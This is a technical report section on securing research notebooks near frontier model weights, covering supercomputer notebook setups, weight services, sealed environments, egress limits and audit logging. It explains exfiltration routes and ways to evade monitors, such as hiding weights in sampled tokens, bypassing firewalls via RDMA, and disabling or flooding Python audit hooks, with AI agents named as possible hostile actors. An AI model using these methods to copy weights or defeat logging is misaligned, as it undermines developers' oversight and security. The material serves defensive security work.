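If the group needs one kernel, the administrator can create an account for the project and run the kernel under it. The account should have only the rights that every member has. Alice and Bob's account should get access to the weights only after both people are approved for them, and the same applies to the questions. Members must keep their personal passwords out of the kernel. If a new member has fewer rights than the account, the administrator has to reduce the account's rights or keep that person out. The operating system records only the project account, so the team still can't tell from its logs who did what.

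A project group is a weaker measure. At Lincoln Laboratory, a project's leaders approve the members of its group, and a user can let the group connect to their server. But the server still runs as that user, so colleagues who send code to its kernels also get the user's personal rights. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some users find the approval process bureaucratic, but consider it a useful way to teach people the rules for handling data.

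### How San Diego secured its notebooks

*The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes decisions the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) made around 2020 about supporting notebooks for thousands of accounts. JupyterHub needed access to users' home directories, and the plan was to run it as root on a login node. The centre's policy did not allow this, because an attacker who took over that one web service could have reached every user's account.

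Without a Hub, users started notebooks from the command line. These servers used plain HTTP, which doesn't encrypt traffic, so anyone listening on the network could steal a notebook's address and password. Thomas and colleagues call a notebook a backdoor into the user's account. Many users were careless with the address, and many slowed everyone else down by running notebooks on the login nodes.

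The staff first tried to teach users two safer methods. One was HTTPS with a certificate the user makes. This encrypts the traffic, but browsers don't trust such certificates, and an attacker can impersonate the notebook with another untrusted one. The other was an SSH tunnel, which protects the traffic well, but some networks drop an idle tunnel after a minute or two. Users also have to find the right port and sometimes set up a second tunnel through a login node. The staff concluded that users given a difficult manual task "will do the easy insecure thing they've always done".

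Satellite is a reverse proxy, a web server that passes requests on to other servers. It uses its own kind of token, separate from the one Jupyter requests at login.

1. The user runs a script on the login node. The script asks Satellite for a token, which determines the notebook's web address, and prints that address.
2. The script saves the token where the batch job can find it and submits the job. The user can open the address immediately and sees a waiting page.
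3. When the job starts on a compute node, it finds the notebook's port and sends the port and the token to Satellite.
4. Satellite records a mapping from the web address to that node and port. A scheduled task then puts the mapping into effect.
5. The user reloads the page. The browser connects to Satellite over HTTPS with a certificate it trusts, and Satellite passes the traffic to the notebook.
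6. Satellite removes the mapping after a set time, which can't exceed the cluster's limit for batch jobs. The job can also remove it earlier.

Satellite accepts token requests only from inside the cluster and maps addresses only to machines there. Each notebook has its own subdomain, so the browser doesn't send one notebook's cookies to another. The staff also recommend a domain that clearly marks the pages as users' content, so that an attacker can't easily use a page to imitate the centre's official site.

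The Satellite token needs protection until the job uses it, because Satellite sends visitors to whichever machine presents the token. Someone who stole it before then might direct the user to a fake notebook. Satellite also doesn't identify visitors, so the notebook still needs its own token or password.

Traffic between Satellite and the compute node is still plain HTTP. The staff accepted this because the same internal network already carried users' home directories unencrypted. That reasoning suits a centre that trusts its network, but it is weaker near frontier weights, where defenders have to plan for an intruder who can listen inside the cluster. The unencrypted storage traffic would also need fixing there. Thomas and colleagues planned to look into encrypting the internal link too.

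Satellite has been in production since autumn 2020, on several of the centre's systems. More than 60 participants used it at that year's summer school. Thomas and colleagues report that users generally find it easy to use, but they don't count how many still started unprotected notebooks, so there is limited evidence that habits changed. The staff also wrote a more capable launch script called galyleo. SDSC's training page *Secure connections to the Comet Supercomputing using SSH Tunneling*, updated in April 2024, directs users to it.

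### Where other centres run notebook servers

NERSC had a similar problem in 2015, when its staff noticed users reaching their own notebooks through SSH tunnels. NERSC adopted JupyterHub but first ran it on separate machines outside the supercomputers. Later, the Hub used SSH to start each user's server on a supercomputer's login node. This let NERSC offer a central login without running the Hub as root on a login node, which SDSC had objected to.

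Moving the Hub reduces what an attacker can reach directly, but the Hub must still be able to start a server for any user. *Jupyter security map* notes that an attacker who compromises the Hub also compromises the components that log users in and start their servers. A team should therefore protect the Hub as carefully as the cluster's administrator accounts.

By September 2023, NERSC had more than 1,500 Jupyter users a month. They can now choose among several kinds of server, and most use a login node shared with other users. On a shared GPU node, a user gets one of the four GPUs, and other users' jobs may run on the same node. Users can also reserve whole nodes.

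| Centre | How a session starts | Where the server runs |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | A script gets a Satellite address and submits a job | Compute node |
| NERSC | JupyterHub login with a password and one-time code | Login node, shared GPU node or reserved nodes |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Login to a web portal that forwards the connection | Any compute node, with one user per node |
| Argonne | JupyterHub login with multi-factor authentication | Compute node, through a job queue |
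| Canadian national clusters | JupyterHub form for time, memory and GPUs | Interactive job |

The Argonne entry is based on *Jupyter Notebooks on Supercomputers* (2025), a set of course instructions, and the Canadian one on notes by NeuroAnalytics. These centres mostly serve open science, so their choices are useful as working designs but aren't evidence that the designs would protect weights from a capable attacker.

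For work near frontier weights, NERSC's reserved nodes and Lincoln Laboratory's arrangement are better examples to follow than a shared login node. The main drawback for researchers is waiting. NERSC gives notebook jobs high priority and lets them interrupt some other work, but it cancels a request if no node is free within ten minutes. The server also stops when the job ends, which unloads the model, whereas a server on a login node can sit idle for up to 16 hours before it stops. A team that moves notebooks onto reserved nodes should set aside enough of them for interactive work and allow jobs to run for a full working day, so that researchers have no reason to go back to starting their own servers on the login nodes.

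## Keep frontier weights out of a kernel's reach

Private home directories and reserved nodes keep one researcher's code away from another's kernel, but they don't help when hostile code runs in the kernel of someone allowed to use the weights. That code could come from a downloaded notebook, a stolen login, a dishonest employee or an AI agent, and the kernel runs it like any other cell. A team with frontier weights should assume that any cell may be hostile, and ask what data the cell could read and where it could send that data.

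On an ordinary cluster, a cell can read every file its account can open, everything in the kernel's memory, and any password or cloud key in the kernel's settings. It can send data to the internet, shared folders, other machines in the cluster, or the researcher's browser.

A team can shorten these lists in three ways. It can give the kernel only the results of work on the model. It can let the kernel call a service that holds the weights and returns limited answers. Or it can let the kernel load the weights inside a sealed environment that restricts what data can leave.

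### Kernels that work only on results

Separate jobs can run the model and save evaluation scores, transcripts or training curves to a folder that the notebook reads. A researcher can use these files to compare training runs, study a model's mistakes and draw plots, and can develop new methods on a small public model. But if a result is surprising, the researcher has to submit another job to look inside the model and find out why.

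The weight storage must deny access to the notebook's account. Leaving the weight folder off the kernel's machine isn't enough, because a cell could use a stored credential to connect to the storage directly. If notebooks can run any script as a job and jobs can read the weights, a hostile cell can also submit a script that copies weights into the results folder. The job system should therefore run only reviewed code and let the notebook supply only settings, such as the name of a test. A size limit on each job's results would help catch mistakes in the reviewed code.

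A hostile cell can still take the results, the research code and any credentials in the kernel. According to RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An egress limit does little to protect these algorithms, because the code for one may be smaller than a megabyte. RAND's central recommendation is to divide information among projects. For notebooks, this means each kernel should read only its own project's code and results.

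### A service that holds the weights

A weight service runs the model on its own machines and answers requests from kernels. RAND accepts this as one arrangement for SL3, provided the security team has certified that the service is hard to abuse to extract the full weights. For ordinary use, the service could accept text and return tokens (words or parts of words) or logits (the model's scores for each possible next token).

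Fine-tuning needs more than text, and RAND suggests two functions for it, open only to trusted researchers. Together they would work like this:

1. The kernel sends the service embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the input to the model.
2. The service runs the model and returns the results of its final layer.
3. The kernel measures how good those results are, using whatever formula the researcher has written. It also calculates gradients, which show how the measure would change if each result changed.
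4. The kernel sends the gradients to the service, which carries them backwards through the model and returns only the gradients of the inputs.

The researcher can change the formula freely because it runs in the kernel, away from the weights. A service that accepted the formula as code and returned its value would be much less secure. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract weights from such a service. The formula could return weights instead of a measurement. A function that returns any one weight the caller chooses is also unsafe, because a program can call it until it has them all. The service should also refuse Python's "pickle" files, a common way to send data between Python programs, because loading one can run code.

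Interpretability researchers often need activations, the numbers a model produces at its intermediate layers. RAND's examples return only the final layer's output, so a team would have to add functions that return activations from a chosen layer or that change them and continue the run. Many experiments could then work through the service. Researchers who want to edit individual weights or analyse a whole weight matrix would need either a reviewed function for each operation or a sealed environment.

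Activations are large. If a model has 100 layers and represents each token at each layer with 10,000 two-byte numbers, the activations for a 1,000-token prompt take 2 GB. If the researcher only needs the average over tokens at one layer, the service can calculate it and return 20 kB.

Activations can also reveal weights, because someone with enough of a layer's inputs and matching outputs can often work out its weights. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary public access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models, a small part of each model. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how hard it would be to extract weights through queries, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

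A limit on total volume is useful because it doesn't depend on settling that disagreement. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't steal more than 10 GB of anything, whatever the method. A weight service should therefore count tokens, logits, activations and gradients against one limit. It should track total use both for each person across all their sessions and for everyone together.

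In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe a shared model service on the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer. They split a model with 405 billion parameters across two machines and gave users one address for their requests. With network isolation on, the service produced tokens about three times as fast as the centre's own recommended set-up. They had not tried to make it faster, so the gain may come from differences in configuration, but the test does suggest that isolation need not slow a shared service. The model's weights were already public, so the test wasn't designed to show how well the service would protect secret ones.

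An intruder who takes over the service itself can read the weights and try to hide them in ordinary replies. A model usually chooses at random among several likely next tokens, and the intruder could make those choices carry data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching each outgoing message to an incoming request, so that the server can't send data without a request. It also recommends strong identity checks on the people who make requests.

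*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that checks replies for hidden data and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. On four models, the test quickly caught attacks that ignored the expected random choices. Within 250 replies, it missed some attacks that took those choices into account and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder would need about 270 trillion tokens to send 1 TB of weights, but only about 8,500 to send a 256-bit encryption key. The service's machines should therefore hold no keys or passwords that would be useful elsewhere.

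### Loading weights in a sealed environment

Some researchers need to run arbitrary code next to the weights, for example to debug training or invent a new interpretability method. RAND accepts two setups for this at SL3. In one, people upload code and data through an input-only connection, and a second connection returns results at a strictly limited rate. In the other, researchers work on an isolated computer or network with every external connection disabled, in a room that storage devices can't enter or leave. They can see unlimited output there, because RAND assumes that people can take little out of the room in their memory or on paper.

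RAND's example of a limited rate is 400 KB an hour, or about 111 bytes a second. RAND also gives this as about 100 bits a second, which is roughly a ninth of the true figure, so an administrator should use the hourly number.

A hostile cell in a sealed environment can read all the weights, and what it can take depends on the exits. For a notebook, the team could arrange them as follows:

1. The scheduler starts a fresh machine for one researcher, with the weights available to read but not change. The Jupyter Server and kernel both run inside.
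2. The network blocks every connection except those to a gateway outside the environment.
3. Code and data enter through a one-way upload. Software packages come from a copy inside the environment, because even a request for a package can carry data in the name it asks for.
4. The gateway passes the notebook session to the researcher's browser, counts the data and cuts the connection at the limit.
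5. When the session ends, the system deletes the disk and clears the GPU's memory.

The gateway has to run outside the environment because hostile code in a cell might change any limit enforced inside it. Researchers may use tools that send training measurements to an outside website, and cloud machines often send logs to a central service. The team should block these connections or count them against the same limit.

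Isambard-AI also has a prototype sealed environment, designed for sensitive data such as medical records. Approved researchers submit jobs through a proxy to a cluster with no direct public connection. An access network holds the approved software images, and the environment encrypts stored data. Watson and colleagues built it for batch jobs, so a team that wanted notebooks would also need a gateway for the browser session.

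### What isolated code shares with the host

A boundary protects the weights only if it separates the kernel from either the weights or every route for sending them out. A virtual machine with the weight folder attached may protect its host well, but notebook cells running in it can read the weights. The table lists common boundaries in rough order of strength, though a carelessly configured virtual machine can be weaker than a carefully configured container.

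| Boundary | What a cell shares with the host | What could let it out |
|---|---|---|
| Unix account | Linux, the file system, usually the network | A loose file permission or a flaw in Linux |
| Container | The running copy of Linux and its drivers | A flaw in Linux, or a container with too many rights |
| Sandbox such as gVisor | A smaller part of Linux | A flaw in the sandbox or in that part of Linux |
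| Small virtual machine | The processor and the virtual-machine software | A flaw in either one |
| Separate hardware | Networks, storage and management systems | A credential or service that reaches across |

A program makes a system call whenever it asks Linux to open a file or a network connection. A simple filter blocks calls the program shouldn't need. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, goes further by handling most calls in its own code, which imitates Linux. This gives hostile code fewer chances to exploit a flaw in the real Linux kernel. gVisor slows programs that make many calls, but long GPU calculations usually make few.

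A small virtual machine has its own copy of Linux. Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon, can start one in a fraction of a second. Code in a cell that takes control of that copy must still break through the virtual-machine software to reach the host.

RAND's SL3 rules require weights to be stored on dedicated devices, apart from less secure applications. A team that wants to meet SL3 can't run ordinary notebooks on a machine that stores weights, even in a separate virtual machine. Virtual machines and other lighter boundaries are still useful for separating researchers from one another.

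### GPUs and fast networks

Programs use a GPU through a driver, a large piece of software that normally runs as part of Linux on the host. A container with a GPU can send requests to that driver, so a flaw in the driver might let code in a notebook cell escape the container. RAND noted in 2024 that people kept finding serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate. gVisor helps less here because it passes GPU requests to the host's driver.

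A virtual machine with a whole GPU to itself can run its own driver, so an attacker who exploits a driver flaw gains control of that machine but not the host. The cluster still has to clear the GPU's memory before the next user gets it. RAND also cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw from January 2024 that let a program read data another program had left in GPU memory. Clearing memory between jobs doesn't protect against such a flaw when several people use the GPU at once, so kernels that handle weights should not share a GPU.

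Fast network cards can bypass the host's controls in a similar way. Supercomputers often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data between machines without using Linux's normal network code, so a Linux firewall doesn't filter this traffic. Watson and colleagues found that, by default, containers on one Isambard-AI machine shared access to these cards. The network runs at 200 gigabits a second, so 1 TB of weights could reach another machine in the cluster in about 40 seconds.

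Watson and colleagues fixed this by giving each container its own numbered private network, which the hardware switches enforce. To test this, they gave a third container the identifiers of two others that were exchanging data, and it still couldn't connect. Large transfers ran at full speed. However, jobs that used the fast network had to run with broad rights on the host, which they acknowledge weakens the isolation. A team should test its egress limit over the fast network as well as the ordinary one.

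### What confidential computing protects

The boundaries above mainly protect a host from the code it runs. Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from its host, including the administrators and the cloud provider. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host can't read, and some GPUs extend the protection to their own work. A typical set-up has four steps:

1. The owner stores the weights in encrypted form.
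2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware signs a statement that contains a hash of the software inside.
3. A key server checks the signature and the hash, and releases the decryption key only if both are correct.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

If the approved software is Jupyter, the hash check doesn't cover the code in the cells, the same gap that binary allowlisting has. Confidential computing in a sealed notebook environment can therefore hide the weights from an administrator, but hostile code in a cell can still read them.

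Confidential computing is much more useful for a weight service than for a kernel. At SL4, RAND wants the protected environment to run only audited and signed code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the response. It also wants the encryption key to be generated inside the environment and never leave it. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but in 2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production on GPUs, and the GPU versions then available did not protect against physical attacks. An assessor should check what the organisation's own hardware supports now.

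### How long it takes to copy the weights

The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. At 4 bits it takes up half as much, and RAND says 4-bit versions perform decently, so a thief could convert the weights to 4 bits before sending them.

| Limit on outgoing data | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy | 4-bit copy, ten sessions each at the limit |
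|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 143 years | 14 years |

The last column shows why a per-session limit is weak. A thief can open more sessions, use stolen accounts or work with a colleague. The limit has to cover the total data leaving the environment. Data can also leave through a second environment that has its own copy of the weights.

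A partial or compressed copy may also be valuable. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each token, and RAND suggests that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression makes theft more practical, and suggests that defenders could make weights harder to compress. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory. For the 1 TB model, that means planning for a theft of 100 GB, which would take 11.6 days at 100 kB/s.

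The team can also work backward from the delay it wants. To make a 100 GB theft take a year, it would have to limit the whole group to about 3 kB/s, or about 9 MB per day for each of 30 researchers. At 100 kB per plot, each researcher could view about 90 plots a day, or fewer with a lot of text output. A daily allowance suits notebooks better than a fixed rate, because researchers look at several results at once and then think for a while.

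This calculation depends on the model being large. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and an attacker could copy it out in under two days at 100 kB/s. RAND warns that rate limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it. By the arithmetic, the first group is right about reading short text results and the second about exporting activations. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests reducing the conflict by compressing ordinary text, which shrinks far more than weights do. In its strictest design, the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply.

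Restricting transfers between components inside the cluster can also help, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends. A kernel that uses a weight service never needs to receive the whole model, so the link between them can be slow enough for the team to notice an attempt to copy the model. A kernel in a sealed environment has to load the weights quickly, so the team can't tightly limit the link it loads them over.

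### Notebook output as an exit

A kernel with no internet connection can still send output to the researcher's browser, where a dishonest researcher could save weights printed as encoded text or drawn as an image. Jupyter Server limits output to about 1 MB a second by default, but this is meant to keep a runaway cell from overwhelming the browser. The researcher can usually change the limit, and even at the default could extract a 4-bit copy of the 1 TB model in under six days.

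The browser can also leak data without the researcher's help. A hostile cell can output JavaScript that runs on the researcher's laptop, which may have normal internet access. The gateway should allow plain text and PNG images and remove HTML, SVG and JavaScript, though this also disables interactive charts. It can't detect weights hidden in a harmless-looking image, so it still has to count every byte.

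File downloads, terminals and error messages use the same connection and need the same limit. Saved notebooks contain their output, so they should stay inside the sealed environment. A tool that copies them elsewhere would bypass the gateway.

Some teams may prefer to stream a remote screen to the researcher as video, so that JavaScript from a cell runs on the remote machine instead of the laptop. But video uses much more data than text and small images, which makes a tight limit on data transfer impractical. A cell can also still draw data on the screen for someone to record.

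### RAND's rules for access to weights

RAND's access rules become much stricter at SL3. The figures in the table are mostly examples that RAND expects security teams to adjust.

| Level | Access to the weights | Limit on what leaves |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access control and a log | None stated |
| SL2 | Employees who need access, with a hardware key for each interaction or after a short pause | None stated |
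| SL3 | Up to 100 people with limited output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can copy weights | Less than 1% of the weights' size a year, where users run their own code with limited output |
| SL4 | Through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code | 5% a year across all connections, enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | In person on an isolated network and never alone, or through devices that can't output weights | 50 GB a month from an isolated network |

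At SL3, nobody has permanent access, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. These controls would be hard to apply to each notebook cell, but they are practical for a weight service's code or a researcher's request to open a sealed environment.

Some of RAND's output limits are inconsistent. For SL3, it suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, and mentions 50 accounts as a possible maximum. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 GB would leave in a year, more than a 4-bit copy of the 1 TB model. RAND's example limit of 1% of the weights would allow only 10 GB. The SL5 limit also adds up to 600 GB a year, compared with 50 GB at SL4 for the same model. At SL5, however, several people must approve each removal of data, and the storage device can hold only a small fraction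 of the weights. A team that copied the SL5 monthly limit without those checks would have much weaker protection.

At SL4 and above, a notebook session can't cross the boundary to an ordinary laptop, because the hardware at the boundary accepts only simple requests to run or train the model. The researcher has to either use a weight service from outside the boundary or work inside it. RAND expects some interpretability research at SL5 to happen inside the isolated network.

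### What Anthropic says publicly

Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, one of the company's own safety standards, describes preliminary limits it had placed on how fast data could leave the environments that hold model weights. To set them up, the company had to learn how data was flowing out of its systems, which also improved its ability to detect attacks. According to Anthropic's announcement of the same measures, the aim is to make the limits low enough that copying weights unnoticed becomes very difficult. Neither document gives the actual rates.

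Employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. This makes it harder for someone with one stolen account to reach the weights. But Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, and defines them to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. A researcher who can get approval to load weights in a notebook would fall into that group, so ASL-3 isn't meant to stop the person best placed to copy weights through a kernel.

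Anthropic's (2026) Responsible Scaling Policy page still lists a non-binding plan from October 2024 to give researchers easy-to-use tools "without direct access to model weights". The plan resembles a weight service, but Anthropic doesn't explain there how the tools work or whether they replaced notebooks.

Anthropic has also tested stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a small mock research environment with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections. In February 2026, the company's candidate projects also included a study of using confidential computing throughout model research, but the two projects it started in April did not include this study. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

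By 19 October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure lost productivity, but had not focused on matching physical security. It had started using some of the controls it identified and planned to move systems that run models into isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The check is designed to detect tampering and would not by itself stop someone from copying the model.

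The security chapter of the 2025 report and the 2026 roadmap don't mention notebooks, so an assessor should ask whether researchers' kernels may load frontier weights, whether the data limits count notebook output, and what happens to a running kernel when temporary permission expires. The system must stop the kernel when permission expires, or any weights already loaded will stay in its memory.

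## Record what was run

Isolation and egress limits restrict what a hostile cell can do, but the team also needs to detect attempts to get past them. Suppose an alarm shows that one research node sent out far more data than usual at 15:10. The team needs to know who sent the cell responsible, what code ran, which files and weights it accessed, and what data left the machine.

A standard Jupyter installation doesn't keep good enough records to answer these questions well. The saved notebook may differ from the code the kernel ran, and according to *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, Jupyter's logs mostly help developers track usability and performance, not abuse. A team can add recorders in five places.

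| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitor | Addresses, times and sizes of connections | Code in encrypted traffic; activity within one machine | Network administrators |
| Login proxy | The user's name and the cells sent through it | Cells sent by another path; what a cell does | Proxy administrators |
| Jupyter Server | Text of cells, with the account that sent them | Direct connections to the kernel; imported code | The user, if the server runs under their account |
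| Kernel | Code that Python compiles; files and connections opened through Python | Work done in compiled libraries and other programs | Any cell |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Text of cells; use of data already in memory | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |

### Encrypted WebSocket traffic

Zeek is an open-source tool that passively monitors the network traffic passing it, so a notebook user can't turn it off from a cell. It logs every connection and details such as the web addresses requested.

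HTTPS encrypts the WebSocket that carries cells, so Zeek can record only where the connection went, when, and how much data it moved. This is enough to reveal a large upload to an unfamiliar machine, but not to identify the code that caused it.

Decrypting the traffic is not enough to recover cells. According to Zeek's documentation, its WebSocket log contains the time, endpoints, requested address, browser type and protocol options, but no messages. A team also needs an add-on that understands Jupyter's messages and separates the kernel channels that Jupyter merges into one WebSocket.

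The login proxy is a better place to read cells because it already decrypts the browser's traffic. Near frontier weights, it should write the record itself and re-encrypt the traffic before passing it on, unlike the Satellite proxy that Thomas and colleagues built. The login proxy must also check each person's login, or the record will show only which notebook received the cell. No proxy captures cells that arrive through an SSH tunnel.

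### Recording in the Jupyter Server

A team setting up notebooks for work on US federal data had auditors who wanted to know what users were doing. In *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel*, Elgridly (2017) asked Jupyter's developers how to log every cell. Thomas Kluyver, one of the developers, replied that no setting did this and suggested two methods.

One way to record what was run is to attach a second client to each kernel, since a kernel normally broadcasts the code it receives. The recorder would have to find every new kernel, and it would miss code sent with broadcasting turned off. Kluyver thought it might be more robust to put the recorder in the server, at the point where it passes a message from the browser to the kernel. That method misses code from anyone who connects to the kernel directly.

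Elgridly chose the second method. Asked in 2020 how it had gone, Elgridly said the team had instead satisfied its auditors by monitoring network use, alerting on large outbound transfers and sometimes confining transfers to a private cloud network. This was a sensible substitute for an auditor worried about data leaving, but it would not have helped anyone reconstruct what a user ran.

Jupyter Server now has a clearer place for such a recorder, an interface with one function for messages going to the kernel and another for messages coming back. An administrator can write a version that also saves a copy of each message with the logged-in user's name. Terminals use a separate connection and need their own recorder. The server usually runs under the researcher's account, where a hostile cell can tamper with it, so the recording server should run under a different account or on a different machine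 from the kernels.

The Jupyter applications also share an event system, Jupyter Events, for writing structured records. JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry* explains that an administrator has to configure a destination to receive the Hub's events. When the Hub starts or stops a server, it records an event that names the server's user. It records no event when a server stops because its machine failed, or when an attempt to start a server fails, because it records only actions that succeed. The events help to establish whose server was running at 15:10, but they contain no code.

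Two other kinds of recorder capture cells before they reach the server. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025) describes a browser extension that sends each of the user's actions in a notebook to a separate server, in enough detail to rerun the notebook later. The extension suited volunteers in a study of how people program, but it is a weak security control because the user has to activate it and it does not capture code sent without the notebook page.

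The other kind records what AI agents run. Datalayer's *Hooks & Observability* describes how Jupyter MCP Server can record each execution with the kernel's identifier, the number of outputs and the first 200 characters of the code. Malicious code could come after those characters, so a team should save the whole cell. Datalayer's sample logging handler also lets the agent continue if logging fails. That is reasonable for ordinary work, but a kernel with access to weights should not run new cells until logging works again.

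### Python's audit hooks

The text of a cell doesn't always show what the cell does. A short cell can download and run a program, or import a file with thousands of lines. To record that code, a team needs a recorder inside Python.

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed the audit hooks that Python has had since version 3.8. An audit hook is a function that Python calls when it is about to do something a security team might care about, such as compiling code, importing a module, opening a file, using a network connection or loading a compiled library. Python gives the hook the name of the event and some details. When a cell downloads text and runs it, the hook receives that text as Python compiles it.

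Dower also proposed a second hook for files that Python opens to run. This hook can check or save each imported file. Python keeps compiled copies of modules and may load one without compiling the source again, so a team that records only compilation would miss those modules. Dower advises using both hooks to trace all the code that runs.

With no hook installed, most of Dower's benchmarks ran between 5% faster and 5% slower than before. Dower didn't benchmark an active hook, so a team should time its own.

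NERSC built a simpler recorder to measure Python use. *Monitoring Scientific Python Usage on a Supercomputer* (Thomas, Stephey and colleagues, 2021) describes the package, which records imports and job details. It showed that more than 30% of the centre's users ran Python on its Cori supercomputer in 2021. A list of imported modules is smaller and less intrusive than a log of code, but a malicious cell can copy weights using the same modules as a legitimate one.

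### Why a cell can defeat a recorder in its own process

An audit hook misses work that Python doesn't do itself. A compiled library can open a file or a connection without raising an audit event. If a cell starts a separate program, the hook can record the start but not what the program does next.

The larger problem is that the kernel runs the hook and the cells in one process, where they share memory and permissions. Code that can write to arbitrary memory can change the hook or turn it off. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* warns that malicious code "can trivially disable or bypass hooks" added from Python. It tells developers to add security-critical hooks through Python's C interface before the interpreter starts, and warns about modules such as `ctypes`, which let Python code change memory directly. Removing `ctypes` would be impractical on an AI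 cluster because PyTorch, a standard library for training models, uses it.

Hostile code can also add false records. Python lets any code raise an audit event with any name, so a cell could hide its own activity among thousands of fake events.

Python's developers later withdrew the deployment advice in *PEP 551* (Dower, 2017) and referred administrators to their own security experts. Much of the advice is still useful, including its recommendations to install the hook in native code before any Python runs, make it refuse later hooks, and copy the records off the machine quickly. A research cluster can't adopt the whole design, because Dower's sample interpreter accepts only script files, which would rule out notebooks.

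Python raises the compile event before it runs the code. If the hook sends the cell's text to a process under another account and waits for confirmation, the team will have the text of a cell that disables the hook, even if no later record is reliable. Waiting for every file and import event could slow a notebook badly, so the hook might wait only for cell text and send other events in the background.

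### Recording from the operating system

The operating system can record activity by compiled libraries and separate programs because both must ask Linux to open files and connections. Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) began as a network packet filter, but Linux developers made it faster and opened it to general use, which turned it into a tool for tracing the whole system (Wilson 2020, *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*). An administrator can use BPF to log every program start, file opening and network connection on a node, including those that bypass Python.

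A notebook user without administrator rights can't normally change these records. An intruder who gains those rights can stop the recorder, so the team should treat a node that stops sending records as a possible attack.

System records may show that a Python process opened a weight file, but not which cell caused it or why. They also don't show which data a cell uses after the file is open, so the team should record when a kernel loads weights and assume every later cell had access to them until the kernel stopped. RDMA transfers bypass Linux's normal network code, so the team also needs records from the network hardware. With a sandbox such as gVisor, the host's records describe the sandbox's activity rather than the cell's, so the team has to collect records from the sandbox itself.

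### Matching the records for one cell

Suppose a researcher runs a one-line cell that imports a module from a shared folder. The module opens a weight file through a compiled library, waits an hour in the background, then starts a separate program that sends part of the file to another machine.

1. The proxy or Jupyter Server records the researcher's name, the time and the single line.
2. The kernel's hook records the module's source code and the start of the program. It misses the weight file.
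3. The operating system records the file opening, the program, and the connection it makes.
4. The network monitor records the destination and the amount of data.

The researcher may be running a harmless cell by the time the data leaves, so matching events by time alone can identify the wrong cell. The team can use the operating system's records of which process started the program to trace it back to the kernel, then use the hook's record of the module to find the cell. To connect these records, the team needs synchronised clocks and a table linking each kernel to its process number.

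The records also need protection. The attacker in the 2023 cryptomining campaign emptied the victim's system logs, and someone stealing weights would have more reason to. Each recorder should immediately send its records to a separate store, where notebook accounts can't read, change or delete them. Different people should administer the store and the cluster, so that an attacker with one stolen administrator account can't both take the weights and erase the evidence.

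### Cao's proposals and what followed

*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), groups the threats to notebooks into ransomware, data exfiltration, misconfiguration, and the theft of computing power for cryptocurrency mining. The categories overlap because misconfiguration is a way in rather than an attack. Cao called the list incomplete and preliminary.

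Cao's account of monitoring Jupyter at a supercomputing centre is more useful to a security team. Encrypted WebSocket traffic and fast-changing protocols made cells hard to read, even with Zeek. Traffic kept growing, and inspecting all of it might slow the research the monitor protected. The slides for *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* mention a 400-gigabit link and 100,000 notices a day. Cao also expected attackers to work out the detection rules and avoid triggering them, and proposed honeypots at the edge of the network to discover new attack methods before they reached real notebooks.

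Cao called for Jupyter itself to include two tools. One would monitor the network for intruders posing as legitimate users. The other would run inside the kernel, starting with Python's, and log users' commands in detail.

Work on the network tool began before the paper came out. Notes from JupyterHub (2023) describe a workshop that October at which Jupyter and Zeek developers tried to reconstruct notebook traffic. Zeek developers at Corelight released a working WebSocket plug-in. A plug-in for Jupyter's own messages was to follow, though it would need some part of the connection to be unencrypted or decryptable. By January 2024 the joint proposal was "not progressing" because the collaborators lacked time, according to the security group's meeting notes (Jupyter, 2024).

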